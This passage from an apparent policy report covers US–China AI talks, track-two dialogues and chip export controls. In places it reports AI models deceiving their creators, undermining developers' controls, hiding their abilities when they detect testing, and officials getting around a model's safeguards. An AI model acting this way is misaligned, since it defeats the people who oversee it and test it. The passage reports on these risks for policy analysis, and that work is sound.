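Officially, the AI talks were to continue despite this quarrel. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in late August. According to the Chinese readout, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides agreed on a video call between theatre commanders and on a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". Sullivan used the weaker phrase "work towards another round" (American Presidency Project, *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's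 News Conference in Beijing, China*, 2024). On the same trip he met General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of China's highest military body, which no American official had done in eight years.

In 2024, therefore, China let the dispute over Taiwan disrupt only some of its talks with the United States. Beijing had responded to Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan by closing channels on eight subjects, including climate change. In 2024 it used the dispute as grounds for closing the nuclear channel, but it maintained contacts between military commanders and agreed in principle to more AI talks. A dispute over Taiwan clearly can close a channel with China, but which one depends on what Beijing wants from it at the time.

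No second round took place. Biden's administration had less than five months left when Sullivan visited Beijing. In Lima in November, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election, a reporter asked Sullivan whether the next administration would carry out what the presidents had agreed. Sullivan said he had received "no assurances of any kind" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Singaporean institute RSIS (2024) had warned soon after the Geneva talks that a Trump administration might suspend them.

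Asia Society reports that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department's position survived the transition. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about safety talks and more interested in chips and computing power. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September 2026 before the new dialogue began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called it "remarkable" that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI.

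The change of administration explains the lack of talks in 2025 better than the lack of talks in autumn 2024, when the officials who had agreed to a second round were still in office. They may have run out of time, or Beijing may have seen little point in bargaining with a government that was about to leave. The channel also had no required yearly meeting to keep it going, unlike the Soviet–American naval agreement, and after Geneva there was only a promise to talk again.

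### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout has nearly the same sentence, which was modest progress after the Geneva talks. *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, presents the two texts together.

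The two readouts share only one sentence bearing on AI and weapons, and that sentence does not mention AI. According to the American readout, the presidents also affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve safety, and stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese readout contains neither point.

The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still interpret radar and satellite data, report an incoming attack and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject it. A false alarm from the system could still make the wrong choice look like the only safe one. The presidents set no rules for early-warning or decision-support systems, and they did not say how much time or independent information a human needs to be in control. They also did not provide for verification, such as inspections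 or an exchange of technical information.

Closing these gaps would be much harder. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun proposes that the two countries develop more detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks and bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

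The statement required very little of either side. Neither country had to remove a weapon, slow a research programme or sell the other chips. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons, as the security analyst Paul Scharre pointed out in Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). Scharre called strict human control "a low bar to clear". Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of either country handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI, and it is hard to imagine either country's leader wanting to give up that power to a machine.

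MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Lima agreement was not really a bargain, because each government favored human control of nuclear decisions for its own reasons and they negotiated only when and how to say so. This would explain why the lack of verification did not prevent agreement. When a government keeps its nuclear decisions in human hands for its own safety, the only danger from a rival's cheating is that the rival's machine makes a terrible mistake.

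Still, China had not made this commitment before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024). A reporter noted that China had recently declined to sign a declaration in Seoul on AI and nuclear launches, and asked Sullivan whether its position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but said the two sides now had an agreement that they did not have at Woodside. He saw a larger danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

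The statement also gives later officials wording that both leaders have accepted. A general in either country who wanted to automate a launch decision would have to contradict the president's public position. These benefits are modest and depend on later governments continuing to endorse the statement.

It is uncertain how much the Geneva meeting contributed to the Lima statement. AI Safety in China credits the May meeting with producing it, but neither government's readout of the meeting mentions nuclear weapons, and Sullivan held three days of talks in Beijing between the meeting and the statement. Geneva may have helped by making AI a normal subject for the two governments to discuss.

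### Why Geneva produced so little

Commentators who fault the choice of officials disagree about what was wrong with it. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society faults both governments for relying on generalists. The published delegation lists do not settle this, because they name the agencies but not most of the people. They do show that China included the ministries responsible for science, industry and the internet, so its delegation was not purely diplomatic. MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but this fits poorly with the readouts and with the absence of both defence ministries.

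Beijing chose a department for American affairs to lead the talks. Geopolitechs infers that China saw them, like earlier climate talks, partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship. If so, China staffed the talks to suit that purpose, and more engineers would not have changed Yang's instructions. Experts held a more detailed but unofficial exchange in Thailand that month, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The shortage of expert agencies was still a problem when the governments prepared their 2026 talks.

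Mistrust was a deeper problem. Sullivan later said that Chinese officials "naturally" saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, since a limit on advanced AI would probably have kept the country that was behind from catching up. American officials thought that China's military use of AI threatened the United States and its allies. This mistrust made it hard to discuss limits on advanced AI, but it did not prevent the two governments from agreeing six months later on the Lima sentence, which required neither to give anything up.

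The export dispute best explains how the Geneva talks went. Chinese leaders complained about American technology restrictions at Woodside, in Geneva, in Beijing in August and again in Lima. In Lima, the presidents could still publish a sentence on nuclear weapons despite disagreeing about chips, but Geneva had no comparable text to approve, so the complaint could dominate the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of safety talks entirely, but Washington tried that in 2024 and could not stop China from raising them. Xiao makes the more practical suggestion of avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

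The United States' low ambitions also played a part. It had asked only for an exchange of views, and the readouts suggest it got one. Going further would have required more meetings, but the two governments had not held a second by the time Trump took office in January 2025.

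## Unofficial talks among scientists, scholars and former officials

American and Chinese officials held no dedicated talks on AI for more than two years after the Geneva meeting, but private experts from the two countries kept meeting. One of their dialogues began in October 2019, four years before Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside that their governments should discuss AI. These meetings are the closest thing AI has to the Pugwash conferences. Like the Pugwash conferences, they are hard to judge because they are private and most of the evidence for their influence comes from people who attend.

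### How a track-two meeting works

Usually an institution in each country picks a delegation and a foundation pays. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs the 2019 dialogue with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The Brookings paper *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders and says the teams meet in neutral countries. Funding can be sensitive when participants discuss limits on companies. The Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings of AI scientists, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

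Participants agree in advance on what they may repeat outside. At the October 2025 round of a dialogue on the digital economy, everyone spoke off the record, but the delegations then published joint recommendations and their members' names in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Outsiders still cannot learn who made concessions. Brookings and Tsinghua, by contrast, published nothing about their dialogue for its first few years.

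Participants deliver some conclusions to governments in person. During a 2024 visit to China, an American delegation met both the US ambassador and Liu Jianchao, then head of the Communist Party's International Department, according to the Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2024*. Former officials also take part in unofficial talks. Colin Kahl was Biden's undersecretary of defense for policy before leading the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

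The Chinese participants are unofficial in a different sense, because China's leading universities and think tanks belong to the state or the Party. Some hosts are Party bodies, such as the Central Party School, which trains senior officials and was the Aspen Institute's partner for a similar meeting in 2014 (Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2014*). When Brookings first proposed the AI dialogue in July 2019, it approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre. Like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, Chinese participants are less free than Americans to contradict their government, but their officials are probably more likely to read their reports. An institution like Tsinghua could hardly keep up such a dialogue for seven years if Beijing objected, so its attendance is a weak sign of official interest.

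### Brookings and Tsinghua

Participants described the dialogue's methods at a public Brookings Institution webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, one of the dialogue's founders, said that talk of an AI arms race had worried both sides. If each country believes the other doesn't understand how AI can fail, each has a reason to neglect safeguards and rush its own systems into service. So before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful things they did, because they showed each side that the other knew the dangers.

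The teams also worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and deliberately did not say which country the weapon belonged to. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers each side feared most.

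Their best-known product is a glossary, which addresses a translation problem. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security. Participants in the National Committee's dialogue agreed that it does not match the American idea of AI security, which focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. A negotiator who proposes talks on AI *anquan* may therefore have a different agenda in mind than an American would assume.

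The result is two parallel glossaries in which each team explains how its own side defines a term, though Kahl called it "a shared glossary", according to China Daily. The Chinese team started with words as basic as "weapon" in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The American version, the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. That is slow for a field in which the leading models change every few months. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides proposed 20 terms for risks at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and got through definitions of nine, which may partly explain the pace. Parallel glossaries can show negotiators where they disagree before they sign a text that each side reads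 differently, though they cannot settle the disagreement.

The teams had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The meetings continued under three American administrations, and by video during the pandemic. At the webinar, Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, said that new sanctions made the meetings more difficult and that tension between the countries had limited their progress.

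### Did the dialogue prepare the Lima statement?

Members of the dialogue suggest it contributed to the one notable agreement of the Biden years, the November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl told the webinar that the two teams had found they agreed on this principle and were "proud" the presidents had then endorsed it. Forrest, the Australian businessman who founded Minderoo, went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

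The dates allow for some influence. Brookings reported in April 2024, seven months before Lima, that both teams believed humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which is very close to what the presidents later said. But the claim about the glossary is weak. The first six terms the teams discussed included autonomy, lethality and human-machine interaction, but none was specific to nuclear weapons, and the glossary came out only in late August 2024, months after the teams had reported their agreement.

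The dialogue also can't have given Washington the idea, because the United States adopted the principle in 2022, while Kahl was still at the Pentagon. The American experts probably got it from the government. The dialogue could have mattered more in Beijing, which had not made such a commitment before. Chinese participants may have told officials that the Americans were serious and that the wording was harmless to China. That would have been useful, but proving it would require a Chinese memo or a negotiator's testimony, and neither Kahl nor Forrest offered such evidence.

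Sun Chenghao, who works at the Tsinghua centre and might be expected to praise its dialogue, gives a different account. In the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, he goes from the official Geneva meeting to Lima without mentioning the dialogue, and describes track two in general as a "supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks. The dialogue probably made the Lima sentence easier to agree on, but it is quite possible that the presidents would have agreed on it anyway.

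### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have focused on advanced AI in general, especially the danger that humans lose control of it. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The participants met near Oxford in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and called in general terms for coordinated research and policy.

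The next statement was much more specific. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no developer should cross. According to IDAIS, they wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

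At their Venice meeting in September 2024, the scientists proposed a procedure for identifying models that are approaching a red line and checking that they are safe. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), experts would first define early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above the thresholds would have to give its own government a safety case, a quantitative argument good enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release.

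At Venice, the scientists also proposed that national authorities register models, report incidents to each other and prepare joint plans for emergencies. They proposed a set of funds to pay for safety research and for ways to check the claims of developers and, eventually, of other states. The version of the statement printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives a third of AI research and development as the eventual target for these funds, whereas the other text has only "a significant fraction". Either would greatly increase spending on safety.

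In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai to discuss deception by AI systems. It pointed to evidence that some models already try to undermine their developers' controls, and asked for red lines that an international body could verify. By July 2026 the organisers had listed no further meeting on their website.

These statements show that eminent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on detailed proposals, but the scientists most likely to attend such talks are those who worry about losing control of AI, so their views may not be those of most experts in either country. At the Brookings webinar, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Xiao said that Chinese experts debate the question fiercely. An official in Beijing who wanted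 to dismiss the red lines as premature could have found respectable scholars who agreed.

The scientists have had good access to the Chinese government. They met senior officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and the organisers say officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. The organisers' accounts of the four meetings mention no similar session with American officials. But such enthusiasm does not commit a government to anything, and the Chinese delegation that went to Geneva two months after the Beijing meeting reportedly treated fears of runaway AI as academic.

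### The companies in Geneva

Few of the early talks included companies, although companies would have to carry out most safety measures. In July and October 2023, however, staff from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. The *Financial Times* revealed the meetings in January 2024, and other outlets repeated its report. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the participants discussed AI risks and ways to encourage investment in safety research. A negotiator said the organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand.

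The Shaikh Group, which normally mediates conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, organised the talks. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part, according to DailyAI.

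The meetings could achieve less because no one from a large Chinese developer attended. An OpenAI engineer could explain how the company tests a model, but had no counterpart from such a developer who could compare methods or take them back to colleagues. The participants published no results, and most of what the public knows about the talks comes from unnamed participants. Chinese developers have since been more present at larger international meetings, where the Americans also meet people from other countries.

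### The Party's International Department

The Asia Society, an American non-profit, holds a joint dialogue with the Chinese Communist Party's International Department, the Central Committee body that handles the Party's foreign relations. Serving officials take part, which makes the dialogue track 1.5. The first round took place online in October 2023, as Cai reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Liu Jianchao then brought a ministerial-level delegation to New York in January 2024 (Asia Society, 2024), and the second formal round followed in June.

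Zhang Tengjun of the China Institute of International Studies told China Daily that the Track 1.5 format lets policymakers "convey authoritative information" in an unofficial setting. The American guests can learn Beijing's position from people who know it, and officials can hear objections without having to answer them on the record. The format is poorly suited to technical work on AI. At the third round, held in Beijing on 25 August 2026, AI was one of six areas for cooperation, alongside others such as healthcare and food security, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). About 40 people attended, including officials, scholars and business figures, and they called for more exchanges but did not announce any.

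The timing of the rounds suggests this channel depends heavily on official relations. It opened a few weeks before the Woodside summit and held its second round a month after the Geneva talks. The third came more than two years later, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held at least three rounds during that gap. Three dates are not much evidence, but it makes sense that a Party department would wait for a signal from the leadership, while a university centre could continue more quietly.

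### What rivals can safely research together

Experts who want to do more than talk face the problem that a technique for making AI safer can also make it more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer, made models both safer and far more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers which kinds of safety research could avoid this problem.

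They ask four questions about each kind. Could joint work push forward the most advanced AI in general? Could it help a rival catch up or get ahead? Could it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid? And could it give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software? They then rate four areas of research.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
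|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols: shared standards and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

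Bucknall and colleagues judge protocols and verification easier to share than the other two areas, though they do not rank all four. Protocols are easiest because they mostly record what both sides already know. Rivals could, for example, agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report should contain. In verification, they can limit checks to facts agreed beforehand. The Open Skies Treaty did this by allowing flights over other countries' territory only with sensors of a set resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how the owner protects it, and a partner might build in a secret way to fake compliance. The usual remedy for hidden flaws is to publish the code and pay outsiders to search it for them.

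Joint testing is more awkward because testers try to draw out a model's full abilities to find the worst it can do, and the same methods can improve a rival's model. For example, adding "think step by step" to prompts raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their models. Tests for biological or cyber weapons also require knowledge that governments guard closely. Rivals could more safely work together on tests for bias or false statements. Sharing computers is riskier than joint testing because a partner could use them for something else.

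These judgements come from 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese institution. Several have a stake in cooperation, including two from the Safe AI Forum and Bengio, who helped convene IDAIS. The researchers also do not assess how much good each kind of research would do, which is a serious gap. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new. But the general method is sensible, and it fits an older case they cite. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

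*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what a larger group thinks researchers should work on. It came from a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, a year after the first one, and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, all writing in a personal capacity. The steering committee includes Meserole and all four founders of IDAIS.

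The agenda covers assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them once they are in use. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth part, on helping society withstand failures and misuse, because prevention alone had not been enough. One priority is testing models that can tell when they are being tested and may then hide their abilities. Another is the safety of open-weight models, which the contributors estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, shared reporting of serious cyber incidents, and tougher tests of AI's ability to attack computer systems.

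Casper and Mindermann cite Bucknall and colleagues in arguing that research on AI risks is often in everyone's interest, but the two documents have different purposes. An item on the Singapore agenda is important but not necessarily safe to share with a rival. Tests of cyberattack skills, for example, are high on the agenda and among the riskiest to share. Testing whether a model detects that it is being tested looks more promising. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested this as a subject for US–China technical exchanges, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Both countries need reliable tests, and they can discuss this subject without explaining how to build a weapon.

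### Spying, propaganda and lack of authority

Sceptics in Washington have reason to ask which side learns more from these meetings, given the Chinese participants' ties to the state. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* warns that participants could accidentally reveal how advanced their country's offensive or dual-use AI is. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping to published research and safer subjects such as protocols. Inviting only professors and retired diplomats would reduce it further, but participants would learn less, because the engineers who know the most secrets are also the ones whose advice is worth having.

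Another worry is propaganda, since a government can point to friendly meetings as proof that it is responsible while changing nothing. In their 2026 report, Xiao writes that China has repeatedly shown its openness to dialogue and that Washington needs "a shift in mindset". Schneider noted at the webinar that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for China to do the same. However, private meetings are poorly suited to propaganda, and the texts they produce are not always flattering. In the National Committee's 2025 agreement, the Chinese side acknowledged that China could lose market share because of its retaliatory controls on rare earths, and the Americans acknowledged that those controls hurt the US defence industry.

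These groups have no authority, as their organisers mostly agree. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who convenes track-two dialogues on AI, argued in May 2026 that the governments should start talking. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that official talks matter because they bring a "green light from the top in China". Unofficial groups can try out ideas with little at stake and keep people in touch when officials are not speaking. Participants in the National Committee's dialogue said that such talks were often the only working venue for serious exchange in 2025, and they asked for formal links to official talks in 2026.

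### Who can attend

A dialogue fails if the right people cannot attend. The National Committee's participants asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors to get visas for conferences, and to stop unjustified refusals. Organisers can avoid the problem by meeting outside the United States. Brookings and Tsinghua have met in Munich, and none of the four IDAIS meetings took place in the United States. But this raises costs and makes it harder for Chinese scientists to meet the many American researchers and officials who would attend only if the event were in the United States.

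Security laws can also keep people away. In 2023 China widened its law against espionage to cover documents and data related to national security, without clearly defining them. A Chinese engineer might reasonably hesitate to describe a model's failures to Americans, and an American might hesitate to take a work laptop to Beijing. Western universities often expect their researchers to check whether foreign partners have military links or appear on sanctions lists. The number of people who stay away for these reasons is unknown, since few would say so publicly.

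The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. American companies may still talk to listed organisations, and published research falls outside the export rules, but a company's lawyers may prefer that its engineers avoid a listed firm. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, less than a year after Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. Contact can continue after a listing. An employee of Huawei, which has been on the list since 2019, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus along with people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

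## US limits on China's access to chips and models

The Entity List restricts sales to named organisations such as Huawei and Zhipu. Since October 2022 the United States has also required licences to sell advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone in China. It has revised these rules every year since.

### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some slower chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area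 also need one, because a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by combining many of them.

When an export requires a licence, officials may start from a presumption of refusal or weigh each application on its merits. Washington can therefore open or close the Chinese market by switching between these approaches, without changing the threshold.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by bringing a foreign-made chip under American law if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or production tools, as nearly every advanced chip plant does. A separate rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of American parts, usually 25% by value. These controls still apply after the goods are sold, so a Malaysian company, for example,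 needs permission from the US government to resell a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese buyer.

American law can apply even to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies about Huawei's Ascend processors because Huawei may have had them made using American technology without a licence. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, anyone dealing in such chips may need authorisation from BIS.

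The controls on chipmaking tools depend on allies. When Washington acted alone in October 2022, American toolmakers feared that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their Chinese customers. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for the company's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Chinese chipmakers had time to stock up on Dutch machines before these restrictions took effect. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted both countries. The three governments coordinate much as CoCom's members did, but none can veto another's licences.

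### The H20 and H200 reversals

Nvidia responded to each new threshold by designing a chip to fit under it.

| Chip | TPP | Difference from the H100 | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | – | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Slower connections to other chips | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,400 | Much slower processing, more memory | No licence needed until April 2025; sales allowed again from that summer |
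| H200 | About 15,800 | More and faster memory | Closed until December 2025, then open to approved customers |

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold the H800, which had slower connections, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20. The H20 is poor for training, but it runs existing models well because it has fast memory, and text generation speed depends heavily on memory.

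The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked this to a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Nvidia agreed in August to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% going to the government. A rule in January 2026 put chips of this class under case-by-case review and capped shipments of each product to China at half the maker's US sales of it.

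In eight months, Washington went from blocking a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400 to allowing the H200, which has a TPP of 15,800. A payment to the US Treasury does not reduce any danger the H200 poses in Chinese hands, so the sales weakened the American claim that the controls are purely about security. They also showed Beijing that the controls are negotiable.

### The rule of November 2026

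Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that the export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers trained models this way in data centres in South-East Asia and Brazil.

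The rule that BIS filed on 16 November controls the hardware and does not treat renting out computing power as an export in itself. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster point out that the rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers later, even if its operator had no part in the original export. For example, a Brazilian company that bought chips for local customers would need American permission before renting a large block of them to a Chinese developer.

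The threshold is about 760 advanced chips, based on the White House's January 2025 estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 chips, cited in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A block of 760 is tiny compared with the Colossus data centre, but DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 similar chips could complete in about five months. A Chinese developer could also rent smaller blocks from several operators, as long as their data centres do not work together as one system. Separate blocks can answer users' questions but are much less suitable for training a large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's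 *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China, though most sales to American-owned companies there are exempt. It also makes it harder for lesser-known chip designers to show contract manufacturers that their products are not restricted AI chips, because a front company could order chips for a banned customer. In 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a TSMC-made chip inside, which had apparently reached Huawei through another Chinese designer.

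Domestic politics had a lot to do with the rule's timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. A headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleges that his ties to a woman named Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the 2025 trade talks with China, so the Commerce Department was probably not acting without regard to diplomacy.

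Its effect will depend on how officials decide licence applications. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will review applications case by case, according to *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and may still change the threshold.

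### Controls on models, and distillation

The United States has found it harder to control models than chips. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models as part of a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

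Between those two decisions, however, the Commerce Department blocked all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. It did so within days of their release, reportedly because officials had found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

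This control affected allies as much as China. It may also have discouraged safety testing. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. It also reported that some in the British government feared American companies were following their government's protectionism. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* repeated the story in Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

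Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves computing power because the stronger model's owner has already done the compute-intensive trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. American developers' terms of use generally forbid customers from using the answers to build a competing model.

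On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They consider distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development and believe that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, but they do not say that Beijing ordered it. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

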